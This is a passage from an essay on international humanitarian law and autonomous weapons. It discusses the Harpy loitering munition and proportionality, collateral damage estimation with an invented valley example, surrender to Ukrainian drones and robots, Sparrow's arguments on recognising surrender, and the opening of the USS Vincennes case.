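IAI, which makes the Harpy, calls it "fully autonomous and independent" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025) and advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) groups Harpy-class munitions with the Patriot as weapons that can select and attack targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. But IAI developed a datalink in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets remotely, and Bode and Watts could not verify whether or when armies operate the Harpy autonomously.

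Distinction is comparatively easy for a radar-hunting munition, because a radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is a military objective by its nature and often has a recognisable signal. But the signal is the same whether the radar stands in an empty field or beside a crowded bus. The commander who ordered the attack may be unable to call it off, although the enemy crew can do so by switching off their radar.

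### The rule on excessive harm

The rule of proportionality, in article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, requires attackers to weigh expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the anticipated military advantage. Both are forecasts, so an attack can be unlawful even if it kills nobody. An attack that kills twelve people can be lawful if the attacker could not reasonably have expected them to be there. The treaty sets no ratio or maximum number of deaths.

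Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the treaty, but proportionality binds them as customary law.

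The treaty does not say to whom the problem must "become apparent". In a crewed aircraft it would be the crew, or a headquarters that can reach them. The Harpy's seeker provides no information about civilians, so if nobody else is watching, the problem never becomes apparent, and a commander could claim the duty to cancel never arose. That reading would give armies a reason to choose weapons that keep them ignorant. It is also hard to reconcile with the duty to choose weapons carefully. If a commander has another weapon that would do the same job and let someone check for civilians first, article 57 probably requires him to use it.

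IAI sells something close to this. Its *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller munition with a camera as well as a radar seeker, and advertises a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. In Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the company says operators can stop an attack at any stage. But the Mini Harpy flies for only one hour and has a range of 100 kilometres, half that of the larger weapon, so it cannot always replace that weapon. According to Watts and Bode, the Mini Harpy can also attack radars autonomously, so an army that buys the camera will not necessarily use it.

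### Collateral damage estimation and casualty cut-offs

Armies forecast civilian harm through *collateral damage estimation*. The details differ between countries, but the work has five main steps.

1. *Target.* The staff establish what the target is and exactly where it is, and confirm that it is a military objective. They also look for protected sites nearby.
2. *Weapon effects.* They work out how far the blast and fragments could kill or injure people, and add a margin for the weapon's inaccuracy.
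3. *Nearby civilians.* They list the buildings and open places within that distance and estimate how many people would be there at the time of the attack. The estimate for a school would be very different at noon and at midnight.
4. *Mitigation.* If they expect casualties, they try a smaller warhead, another fuse, a different angle of attack or another hour, and estimate again.
5. *Approval level.* They compare the remaining figure with a *casualty cut-off*, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior person must decide.

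With a Harpy, the staff may be unable to complete the first step. If they do not know where the radar is, they can only estimate the harm at each place in the area where it might be and plan for the worst case. Mitigation is difficult for the same reason. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a vendor's page, says that the weapon can dive steeply or at a shallow angle, which affects where the fragments go. But someone who programs the angle before launch must choose it without knowing what will be next to the radar.

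The American version of the method, set out in a 2009 instruction from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also leaves out people whose presence the staff cannot predict, such as pedestrians and drivers on a road. This omission matters little when a bomb lands a minute after someone last looked at the target, but it matters a great deal when a munition may strike hours later.

A casualty cut-off determines who must approve an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to the New York Times, the defence secretary had to approve any air strike that was likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders proposed more than fifty such strikes, and he approved all of them. (Journalists have also reported cut-offs for Israeli strikes in Gaza that varied with the target's rank.)

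The legal test also takes military advantage into account, so its result can easily differ from the cut-off's. With a cut-off of 5, a fairly junior commander could approve an attack that would probably kill four people. If the target were a radar whose battery had run out of missiles, that attack would almost certainly be unlawful. An attack that would probably kill six might be lawful if the radar were about to guide missiles at a full troop transport, but the commander would have to ask a superior to approve it.

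### A two-hour search

In this invented example, an air force plans to send bombers through a valley at night. An enemy radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles usually parks in a lay-by on the valley road, but its crew switch it on only occasionally. The staff program a munition to search for two hours, then launch it. The munition has a radar seeker but no camera or datalink.

At launch, the staff expect a strike to cause 0.5 civilian deaths, mainly because someone might be driving past. Families are also fleeing along the road. The staff estimate a 5% chance in each ten-minute interval that a group of 12 people arrives and stays beside the radar, where a strike would kill them all. They assume at most one such group will come.

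The chance that no group has arrived after n intervals is 0.95^n, so the expected number of deaths from a strike at that time is 0.5 + 12(1 − 0.95^n).

| Time of strike | Chance that the group is there | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0% | 0.5 |
| 30 minutes | 14% | 2.2 |
| 1 hour | 26% | 3.7 |
| 90 minutes | 37% | 4.9 |
| 100 minutes | 40% | 5.3 |
| 2 hours | 46% | 6.0 |

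With a cut-off of 5, the commander has the authority to approve a strike after 90 minutes but not after 100. The munition would attack in either case, because it detects only the radar. If it used the Harpy's full nine hours, the figure would rise to 11.7.

A strike after two hours would kill about 12 people if the group had come and probably one or none if it had not, so six deaths would be unlikely in either case. Anyone who could see the lay-by would know which outcome to expect.

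### What limits, updates and recall would change

The simplest remedy is a shorter search. A 90-minute limit would keep every possible strike below the cut-off, and a one-hour limit would keep expected deaths to 3.7 or fewer. If the cut-off were 2, the munition could search for only 20 minutes. But the radar may stay silent the whole time, and an enemy who knows the limit can wait until it has passed.

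A smaller search area would protect people in the lay-by only if it excluded the lay-by. Suppose the radar sometimes parks on a ridge instead, where the chance of a group arriving is only 1% per interval. If the staff confined the munition to the ridge, the expected deaths after two hours would be 1.9, but the munition would miss the radar on any night when the radar was in the lay-by. A smaller area also takes less time to search, which may let the staff shorten the mission.

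These limits are only as accurate as the staff's estimates. If the true chance of a group arriving were 10% per interval, the expected deaths would pass the cut-off after 50 minutes and reach 9.1 after two hours. Few staffs would know enough about refugee movements to distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% chance.

Updates would reduce the harm more, if someone could still stop the munition. If a drone watched the road and its operator reported the lay-by clear ten minutes before the strike, the expected deaths would fall to 1.1, however long the munition had been in the air. Even if an observer checking just before the strike missed one group in five, a clear report at two hours would cut the expected deaths from 6.0 to 2.2.

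To act on a bad report, the staff would need a datalink to recall the munition. With perfect observation and a recall that worked nine times out of ten, the expected deaths from a mission that would otherwise end in a strike at two hours would fall from 6.0 to about 0.8. But a link also gives the enemy something to attack. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes an enemy who feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a building. An enemy who could falsify the drone's video in the same way could protect the radar for as long as the deception lasted.

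An enemy could also jam the link, as in the example of the bridge. Devitt suggests that a drone may have to withdraw if it loses the channels that normally help it identify targets. The munition could likewise crash itself somewhere harmless if it lost the link. Watts and Bode note that the newest Harpy can reportedly do this when it fails to find its target. But the enemy could then protect the target by jamming, as at the river.

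The military advantage can also change during the search. If headquarters cancels the raid after half an hour, destroying the radar that night may achieve much less. The expected deaths at that point are 2.2, well below the cut-off, but they may now be excessive. A drone watching the road would not reveal the cancellation, so any update to the munition has to reflect changes in the plan as well as the arrival of civilians.

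Bode and Watts want states to limit how long and over how large an area such weapons may operate, and to keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas. The American directive already requires limits on time and area but leaves the figures to commanders. A ban in populated areas would be easier to check than a 5% estimate, though it might not cover an isolated lay-by where refugees might stop.

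### Whether the attack is the launch or the strike

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Lawyers disagree about whether, for a weapon that strikes long after launch, the launch itself is the attack or each engagement is a separate attack.

In the example, the answer affects who must approve the mission. If the radar is equally likely to come on in any of the twelve intervals, expected deaths average 3.8 across all possible strikes. That is below the cut-off of 5, so the commander could approve the whole mission at launch. But if each engagement is a separate attack, a strike after 100 minutes needs a superior's approval, and nobody can stop the munition to ask for it.

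The argument for treating the launch as the attack is that the launch is the last thing a person decides. Article 57 puts its main duties on those who "plan or decide upon" attacks, and a munition cannot have legal duties. Roorda places his central decision at launch for a similar reason. Artillery crews, too, may fire many shells based on one legal assessment.

The campaign group Article 36 has warned that autonomous weapons could broaden the idea of an attack so that one human judgement covers many uses of force. A broad definition can also let the total hide the harm from a single strike. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the advantage anticipated from an attack means the advantage from the attack as a whole, and several other states have said much the same. A commander might launch ten munitions against ten radars and treat this as one attack. Each strike carries 0.5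 expected deaths, and he knows that the tenth would also kill a group of 12. The total of 17 might seem acceptable in return for destroying the enemy's air defences, even if the tenth radar protected an empty airfield.

An attack seems better understood as lasting from launch until the last impact. The duty to "suspend" an attack suggests that people may have to interrupt one already under way. On this reading, the commander must judge proportionality before launch, and he or someone else must revise that judgement if new information arrives. This fits Sari's view that part of the duty to verify a target remains after launch. This reading does not settle how much an army must do to obtain new information, since the treaty requires only what is feasible.

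### Thresholds set before launch

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, lawyers who were then at the US Naval War College, defended preset thresholds in 2013. They thought software could estimate civilian harm, because collateral damage estimation already follows a fairly mechanical procedure. They doubted machines would soon be able to judge military advantage in a complex battle. But they thought people could make that judgement beforehand, set a conservative limit on the harm they would accept for each type of target, and adjust it as the battle changed.

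William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, puts more emphasis on planning. If the staff know how civilians live and move in an area, and keep the search short and the area small enough, the judgement they make before launch can remain valid until the strike.

This approach has considerable advantages, because senior officers can set the limits with legal advice and without the fear or anger of combat. If they are too cautious, the munition will not attack some lawful targets, but that breaks no law.

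However, Schmitt and Thurnher's version needs a sensor that the Harpy lacks, because a munition that cannot count people cannot apply a limit of two deaths. Boothby's version could work with a Harpy, but only if the search is restricted. In the valley, the staff would have to use the doubtful 5% estimate to convert a limit of two deaths into a 20-minute search.

Critics such as Human Rights Watch object that proportionality requires a qualitative judgement in each case, which people cannot reduce to numbers beforehand. Experts have found it hard to agree on the relative values of military advantage and civilian harm. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would weigh them the same way, and proposed the standard of a "reasonable military commander".

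Reasonable commanders differ only within a range, so a preset limit at the cautious end should satisfy nearly all of them when the military advantage varies in ordinary ways. But if destroying the radar would achieve nothing, even 0.5 expected deaths are too many. A preset limit is therefore adequate only if the mission is very short or there is some way of learning that the target no longer matters.

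The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues tried to model the proportionality judgement in software. They designed an "ethical governor" that could stop a military robot from firing. People supplied a value for how necessary it was to destroy the target. The program then searched the available weapons and firing positions for a combination likely to destroy the target while keeping civilian harm to a level acceptable for that value. If it found none, the robot held fire.

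Devitt proposes a Bayesian approach, in which a weapon revises its probabilities as evidence arrives. In the valley, the chance that the group was in the lay-by would be 46% after two hours, and would drop to about 15% if the observer who misses one group in five reported the lay-by empty. Devitt also asks whether a weapon could compare the harm from hitting different corners of a building faster than a person could, and choose the least harmful one. This seems a promising use of software, since each option destroys the same target and the program only has to compare numbers of deaths.

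But any program that compares deaths with military advantage must measure both on a common scale. Suppose destroying the radar is worth 12 points. If each expected death subtracts 3 points, the program will allow a strike with up to four expected deaths, but if each subtracts 6, it will allow only two. Whoever chooses the number of points per death makes the proportionality judgement in advance.

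### When lives and advantage cannot be ranked

The philosopher Atay Kozlovski argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the correct exchange rate may not exist. Sometimes neither of two options is better, but they are not equally good either. In an example he takes from Joseph Raz, someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the choice, but it often would not. The careers are therefore not tied, and a coin toss would not be a fair way to choose between them.

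Some attacks may be like this, as with the two careful commanders who disagreed about the bridge. Better sensors would not help them, because they already agreed on the facts.

Kozlovski accepts that people can sometimes compare things without a common unit. He points out that an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas, though justice has no unit. Likewise, killing fifty people to destroy one unarmed lorry is plainly excessive. The difficulty arises only in cases between the clear extremes.

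In Kozlovski's military example, an officer must decide how to deal with a mutiny over unpaid wages. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to give each consideration a weight and calculate the best response, because several responses may be valid. He similarly objects that if the proximity scale uses each reason's "proximity value" to measure its importance, it invents a unit that may not exist.

He outlines two ways of choosing in such cases and leaves their use in AI systems to future research. One is to replace a vague standard with a more precise version, even though other versions would be equally legitimate. For example, a government might decide that more than two expected deaths are excessive for a single radar in this campaign. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can give themselves a new reason to choose an option by committing to it.

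Governments and senior commanders seem the right people to make the standard more precise. They can apply the same limit to every unit, whereas individual commanders would each set a different one. A partly arbitrary limit is easier to defend if it is the same for everyone and a known person has set it. Governments and senior commanders may set the limit only within the range the law leaves open, and would have to review it when the campaign changed.

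Commitment is less suitable. Chang's theory is about how people shape their own lives, and someone who chooses a career as a clarinetist mostly risks his own income. A commander's commitment to an attack cannot give the people in the lay-by a reason to accept their deaths. At most, it makes clear that the decision was his and that he must answer for it, whereas a munition cannot take responsibility in this way.

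Who set the limit also matters for tracing. Kozlovski distinguishes between being open to blame for a decision, being able to explain it, and having made it in a way that reflects one's own values. In his example, a doctor follows a program's recommendation to give an organ to one patient rather than another. She can justify the choice only if she knows what trade-offs the designers built in. A commander who launches a munition with a limit of five deaths should likewise be able to explain why the limit is five rather than three, and what military advantage the people who chose it had in mind. If a contractor picked the number as a default, perhaps nobody can explain it.

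Kozlovski also mentions a proposal that programs should make no recommendation when the reasons do not settle the choice. He worries that this could make them much less useful if such cases are common. A munition would hold fire instead, which is easier to justify in war than withholding a recommendation is in a hospital. Somebody has to receive the organ, but the law never requires an attack on a military objective. The staff could set the limits low enough to keep the munition out of disputed cases, and leave those cases to an officer who can see the road. They would also have to consider the greater risk that the bomber crews would meet a working radar.

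## Surrender to drones in Ukraine

Before launching a munition, planners can estimate how many civilians will be near a radar, but they cannot know whether a particular soldier will surrender when the weapon reaches him. He may not decide until the last few seconds. If he does surrender, that has to stop the attack on him, even though he is an enemy outside the attacker's chain of command.

Since 2022, Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones and, later, to ground robots. People controlled these machines remotely, so a person recognised each surrender. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise a surrender without a human operator.

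### Who is out of the fight

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. It covers:

1. people in the power of the enemy;
2. people who clearly express an intention to surrender;
3. people whom wounds, sickness or unconsciousness have left unable to defend themselves.

Surrendering soldiers lose their protection from attack if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) note in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* that New Zealand's military manual counts trying to send a radio message as a hostile act. A soldier who raises one hand and reaches for his radio with the other may therefore become a target again.

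The article protects people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat, so failing to look is no excuse. The rule is also customary law and applies in civil wars. It protects soldiers who have surrendered but have not yet been captured, a gap it is meant to close, according to a commentary on the Case Matrix Network's website. A soldier who surrenders to a drone is in that position until he has walked to the enemy's lines.

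The treaty does not list valid signals of surrender. According to the ICRC's commentary, a soldier on land normally lays down his weapon and raises his hands, but if he is taken by surprise he may raise his hands while still carrying it. A program that treated a visible rifle as proof of fighting would kill some people who had surrendered.

A white flag traditionally signals a request for talks, and governments disagree about whether it also signals surrender. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, some Argentinian soldiers raised one, and a British lieutenant went forward with two men to accept what he took to be a surrender. Argentinian fire killed all three. It may have come from other soldiers who did not know about the flag.

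In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that a surrender must be clear and unequivocal. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, an insurgent drew a hidden pistol while arguing with an officer, and the officer's men shot him. The court was not convinced that the insurgent had laid down his arms, because he had shown no intention of surrendering.

### Surrenders to drones and robots since 2022

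In November 2022 a video appeared of a surrender to a Ukrainian drone. Military analysts traced the video to the Donbas region in eastern Ukraine. *Surrender to a drone*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald, quotes a Ukrainian official who called the surrender "an accident of sorts". Because it worked, the Ukrainian army decided to expand on the idea.

The next month, the Ukrainian General Staff published a video in Russian that explained how to surrender to a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, reports that the aim was to make capture safer. Schneier (2022), in *How to Surrender to a Drone*, quotes some of the details. The procedure goes like this:

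1. The soldier contacts "I Want to Live", a Ukrainian project, and receives coordinates and a time.
2. When the drone arrives, he looks directly at it and raises his arms.
3. The drone moves up and down a few metres in reply, then flies at walking pace towards the nearest Ukrainian troops, and he follows.
4. If its battery runs low, it returns to base. He stays where he is and greets the next drone in the same way.

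The operator already knows from the earlier contact that someone at this place and time wants to surrender, so the raised arms only have to confirm it.

Other surrenders have been less orderly. In 2024, Business Insider relayed a Ukrainian drone commander's account that his unit dropped notes promising to spare soldiers' lives and feed them. Some responded with a white flag, gestures or raised hands. Jasutis and colleagues also describe drones that play recorded invitations to surrender over loudspeakers.

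In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced what it called the first surrender to ground robots, which took place in the Kharkiv region. According to We Are The Mighty, flying drones and a robot carrying three anti-tank mines struck the entrance to a bunker. When a second robot approached, two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign that read "We want to surrender". UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drones and robots capture Russian soldiers without infantry in historic operation* adds that drones escorted the survivors to Ukrainian lines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry went in only afterwards.

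The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) apparently tells the same story, with seventeen prisoners and a robot that broadcast "Surrender or die". The commander of the robot unit told CNN that his side had not fired a single shot, which is hard to reconcile with the mines unless he meant only gunfire. CNN journalists Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko found his claim to a world first hard to corroborate (*‘Robots don’t bleed’*).

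A video from January 2026 shows three soldiers leaving a shelter with their hands up and approaching a robot armed with a machine gun. They take off their equipment and lie down, and one of them is bleeding. In *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, Kohlmaier (2026) notes that the robot's manufacturer published the video, that nobody could verify it independently, and that Ukrainian soldiers may have been nearby. He places the surrender near Pokrovsk, while the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* places a surrender of three soldiers that month near Lyman.

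In April President Zelensky announced that drones and robots alone had taken a Russian position for the first time in the war, although his army had claimed much the same nine months earlier. Experts in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) considered the announcement mainly a PR move. Russia also publicizes surrenders to drones. A June report by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, *Дрон помог военному ВСУ выйти к российским позициям для сдачи в плен* (2026), describes a Russian drone that helped a trapped Ukrainian soldier reach Russian positions to surrender.

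The 2022 video and the published instructions are strong evidence that people do surrender to drones. But the numbers and the "firsts" come almost entirely from claims by armies, governments and a manufacturer, all of whom want to advertise their machines. They also have little reason to publish failures. If an operator overlooked raised hands, his unit would probably not release the recording.

### Surrendering to an aircraft in 1991 and 2007

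Soldiers surrendered to a drone long before the war in Ukraine. During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka, an island off Kuwait, waved white cloths at a Pioneer drone from an American battleship. The navy used these drones to direct its guns, so the troops had good reason to expect shelling. The drone could not take them prisoner, but the sailors watching its pictures understood that they wanted to surrender.

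In February 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq were pursuing two men after a mortar attack. According to a military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the men got out of their truck and tried to surrender. A military lawyer reportedly advised the crew that people cannot surrender to an aircraft and that the two were still valid targets. The crew attacked again and killed them.

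The sailors and the helicopter crew had both understood the signal, but the lawyer's advice concerned whether an attacker who cannot take prisoners has to accept a surrender at all. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives some support to the view that such an attacker does not, since it says that accepting the surrender must be feasible. In its example, soldiers fire an anti-aircraft gun at one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before another attacks. The crew of the second aircraft cannot realistically land to capture them.

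Jasutis and colleagues reject this condition because article 41 protects anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and does not say that accepting the surrender must be feasible. They also cite a Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, under which a unit that cannot escort its prisoners must release them unharmed. Their reading seems better. Even the American example offers little support for the 2007 attack, because the gunners in the example had only seconds, while the Apache crew had time to obtain legal advice.

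If the crew had held fire, the men might have driven away and fired more mortars. But trying to escape would have ended their protection, so the crew could have waited to see what they did. The Ukrainian procedure offers another solution, in which the drone leads people to soldiers who can capture them.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) asks whether it would be ethical to use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. He grants for the sake of argument that such weapons can sometimes distinguish soldiers from civilians, but he thinks recognising surrender is much harder, because the weapon must work out what the soldiers are doing and why.

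Sparrow imagines a program that identifies a soldier as a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection from a gun. The program might find soldiers quite well, but a man who had just laid his rifle at his feet to surrender would still match. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2015, and recognising raised arms in a clear picture is probably no longer the main obstacle. Smoke, darkness or a doorway can still hide them.

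Conventions for surrendering differ between countries and kinds of unit, so Sparrow thinks a weapon has to recognise intentions as well as gestures. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent. That is difficult when the enemy is a machine, because he does not know what it can easily recognise. *How a Russian Soldier Can Surrender*, a Ukrainian guide from Dovidka.info, tells soldiers to shout "I surrender!", which is useless if the drone has no microphone. A program trained only on raised hands might not recognise a cardboard sign as a surrender.

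Pretending to surrender in order to attack is *perfidy*, which the law forbids. In at least two ambushes in 2003, Iraqis pretended to surrender and then opened fire when US Marines approached. American troops then became much readier to shoot Iraqis whose surrender looked irregular. Soldiers could exploit a weapon that accepted every surrender signal by raising their hands whenever it came near and fighting again once it had left. Sparrow thinks a weapon might recognise a false surrender if the soldiers fired at it immediately. It would be much harder to judge whether the same unit meant its next surrender.

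Sparrow thinks a weapon should have to recognise surrender even if it cannot take prisoners. But if no troops are nearby to take custody, he argues, soldiers who surrendered to a machine could lawfully rejoin the war after a reasonable time, and armies might come to treat all surrenders to machines as tricks. Even with troops nearby, the prisoners may not be safe. Censor.NET's *During Operation ’Vivaldi’, 3rd Army Corps fighters cleared settlements* describes Russian drones attacking captured Russians and their Ukrainian captors on the way out of the combat zone.

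An army can fail at any one of these tasks while succeeding at the others. In 2007 the Americans saw and understood a surrender but did not accept it because of the lawyer's advice, so even a perfect camera would not have changed the result.

### How reliable a weapon should be

Soldiers also miss surrenders, and Sparrow describes three possible standards for machines. A weapon could be required to recognize surrender as reliably as soldiers actually do, as reliably as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. He does not choose among them, but says that anyone who judges weapons only by how much harm they prevent should accept the lowest standard.

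In December 2024 the Ukrainian army accused Russian troops of shooting five Ukrainians who had come out of a house to surrender. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine says five soldiers trying to surrender executed by Russian military* (2024) reports that the army published drone footage, but that it was unclear when or where the incident took place. If the accusation is true, the Russians probably recognised the surrender and shot anyway. It would be strange to lower the standard for a machine by including such killings in the average human conduct that it has to match.

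A low overall error rate can hide a serious risk to people who surrender. Suppose that 2% of the people whom a weapon would otherwise attack are surrendering, and that it fails to recognize one surrender in ten. It would wrongly attack someone in only two of every 1,000 encounters, but each person who surrendered would have a one in ten chance of being attacked.

*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* warns against treating reliability as a simple measure, since it depends on the context and on the people using the weapon. The paper makes this point against critics who assume that such weapons will be unreliable, but it applies equally to a manufacturer's claim of 95% accuracy. A useful test would report missed surrenders separately from false detections, and would include the distance to the people, the lighting and whether any of them were wounded.

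### Soldiers in the power of a machine

Someone in the enemy's power is also hors de combat, even if he signals nothing. This clearly includes prisoners, but lawyers disagree about whether it includes soldiers who are still free but completely defenceless. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (2021), Umbrello and Wood argue that as autonomous weapons become more capable than human soldiers, the soldiers they fight will more often be in their power even before capture, and that the weapons should then not target them.

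Umbrello and Wood conclude that hors de combat status depends on what each side can do in a particular engagement, so each type of weapon will probably need its own standard. For example, a man with a rifle is dangerous to an infantryman, but he may be no danger to anyone when he is alone in an open field facing an armoured robot that his bullets cannot damage.

This proposal would require an army with better weapons to show its enemies more restraint, which is attractive. But the man in the field could still shoot at the infantry who come after the robot. If he runs for the trees, he is also trying to escape and so loses protection under article 41. Bomber crews have often attacked soldiers who could not hit back, and few governments would agree that this was unlawful. The man also cannot know which standard the robot applies, whereas almost everyone knows what raised hands mean.

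The argument is more persuasive as a reason to give a soldier a chance to surrender. Arkin has argued that robots can hold fire when they are uncertain because they need not protect themselves. The robot in the January 2026 video could wait while three men took off their outer clothing, down to their uniforms, and lay down, although any of them might have had a grenade. An infantry squad would have risked their lives by waiting.

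Waiting helps only if a person or machine then recognises the surrender. Waiting is also easier for a ground robot than for an attack drone with a few minutes of battery left. And armies have reasons to fire other than fear. If the robot is the only thing protecting a trench full of Ukrainian infantry, its destruction could lead to their deaths.

### Human checks, beacons and attacks on objects

The most direct solution is to have a person check each target before an attack. People did this in the Ukrainian cases, and the robot unit's commander told CNN that a human must always make the final decision. Sparrow objects that the weapon would need approval before every attack, since it cannot be relied on to request approval only when someone is surrendering. It would then be useless without a radio link or when events moved too fast, and it would no longer be autonomous.

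For attacks on people, these drawbacks seem acceptable. The person checking must also be able to see the target and have time to react, unlike the F-16 pilot above the clouds. The check would add little if that person were approving attacks on a hundred blurred figures an hour.

Sparrow also considers an internationally agreed electronic surrender beacon. Ships, aircraft and tanks could carry one, but he doubts that every soldier would, let alone every insurgent. Weapons would still have to recognise raised hands unless the beacon became the only valid way to surrender, in which case anyone with a broken beacon could not surrender to a machine.

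Two other problems seem just as serious. An unconscious soldier cannot switch on a beacon, though article 41 protects him too. Commanders may also refuse to hand out a device that makes surrender easier. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi*, Russian prisoners say they surrendered partly because their own commanders threatened them, though they were speaking in a video that their captors released.

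Restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects further reduces the problem of recognising surrender, and the ICRC (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. But many objects have people inside. Sparrow notes that tank crews normally surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the tank. A machine might learn to recognise this, but one that looked only for the shape of a tank would attack the surrendering crew. He also considers weapons that attack only enemies who are firing. Those enemies have clearly not surrendered, but others could legally stop firing whenever the weapon came near, and would soon learn to do so.

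Sparrow prefers to restrict these weapons to settings where surrender poses little problem. Aircraft in flight have no generally accepted way to surrender, and a submarine normally has to surface or use an underwater telephone to do so. A weapon that attacks only submerged submarines is therefore unlikely to hit one that has surrendered.

### Targets that can surrender after launch

Not every weapon has to respond to surrender in flight. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo that takes as long as forty minutes to reach a ship. If the ship surrenders on the way, he thinks its destruction is a tragedy but no war crime, because the person who fired had a lawful target at the time. He describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash". (If the crew can still divert the torpedo, article 57 would require them to do so once they see the surrender.)

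A weapon on a "long leash" searches for hours or months and selects targets that nobody has looked at. Sparrow suggests that using one might be acceptable if the chance of hitting someone who had surrendered were low enough, but he also feels that launching it would be wrong, and he leaves the question open. The answer depends largely on whether the duty to take precautions is owed to people in general or to the particular person under attack. A low average risk might satisfy a general duty, but it would not satisfy a duty to the particular person, because nobody has checked whether that person is surrendering.

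Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish lawful targets misunderstand the principle. As Roorda also argued, people could comply with the law by choosing the right place and time to use a weapon that recognises very little. Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells at infantry, even though a shell cannot detect a surrender either.

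But the gunners have already chosen those infantry when they fire, and the shell lands within a minute or so. A machine that searches for people chooses them after launch, when its own camera may show that they have put their hands up. The duty to verify targets also protects people who are hors de combat, as Article 36 points out, and checking the camera image is clearly feasible if anyone can see it. Limits on time or area cannot replace this check, because a soldier can surrender anywhere, even in the first minute of the search.

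Tracking is therefore necessary at the moment of engagement when a weapon itself selects soldiers on foot, whether healthy or wounded. The same applies to crewed tanks and surface ships if the weapon may encounter them long after a person last checked. An incoming missile or an uncrewed vehicle cannot surrender, so a weapon restricted to such targets has no surrender to recognise.

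## Political aims, escalation and the USS Vincennes

An autonomous weapon's sensors can detect raised hands but not a change in its government's war aims. Political aims matter most when leaders want to use some force without starting a larger conflict, as American leaders did in the Persian Gulf in the late 1980s. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 there, killing all 290 people on board.

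### Escorting tankers in another country's war

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking merchant ships. In 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. The United States' declared aim was to keep shipping moving without taking part in the war, though in practice it leaned towards Iraq. Iran considered the escorts provocative because they made it harder to retaliate for Iraqi attacks.

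That May an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired. The main source for what followed is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, with comments from his superiors. One of them, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that after the *Stark* attack commanders received revised rules of engagement, with emphasis on not having to wait for someone to shoot at them.

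The Navy also told captains in its standing orders for the region, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The orders described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so an aircraft's normal behavior could not much reassure a crew that took this warning seriously.

But the rules also set limits that served the political aim. American ships generally had to keep their distance from Iranian and Iraqi craft to avoid looking provocative. They could enter Iranian waters only to pursue an attacker who still posed an imminent threat.

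### The captain's earlier decisions

At about 07:40 that morning the crew of the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* heard explosions and Iranian gunboats challenging merchant ships. The local surface commander sent the *Vincennes* north to investigate, and the cruiser's helicopter went ahead to watch the boats. At about 09:45 one of the boats fired at the helicopter.

The *Vincennes*'s captain, William Rogers, also took command of the *Montgomery*, and both ships approached the boats at high speed. When two boats turned towards them, Rogers interpreted this as hostile intent. He asked the task force commander for permission to fire and received it. The shooting began at 10:13, and four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

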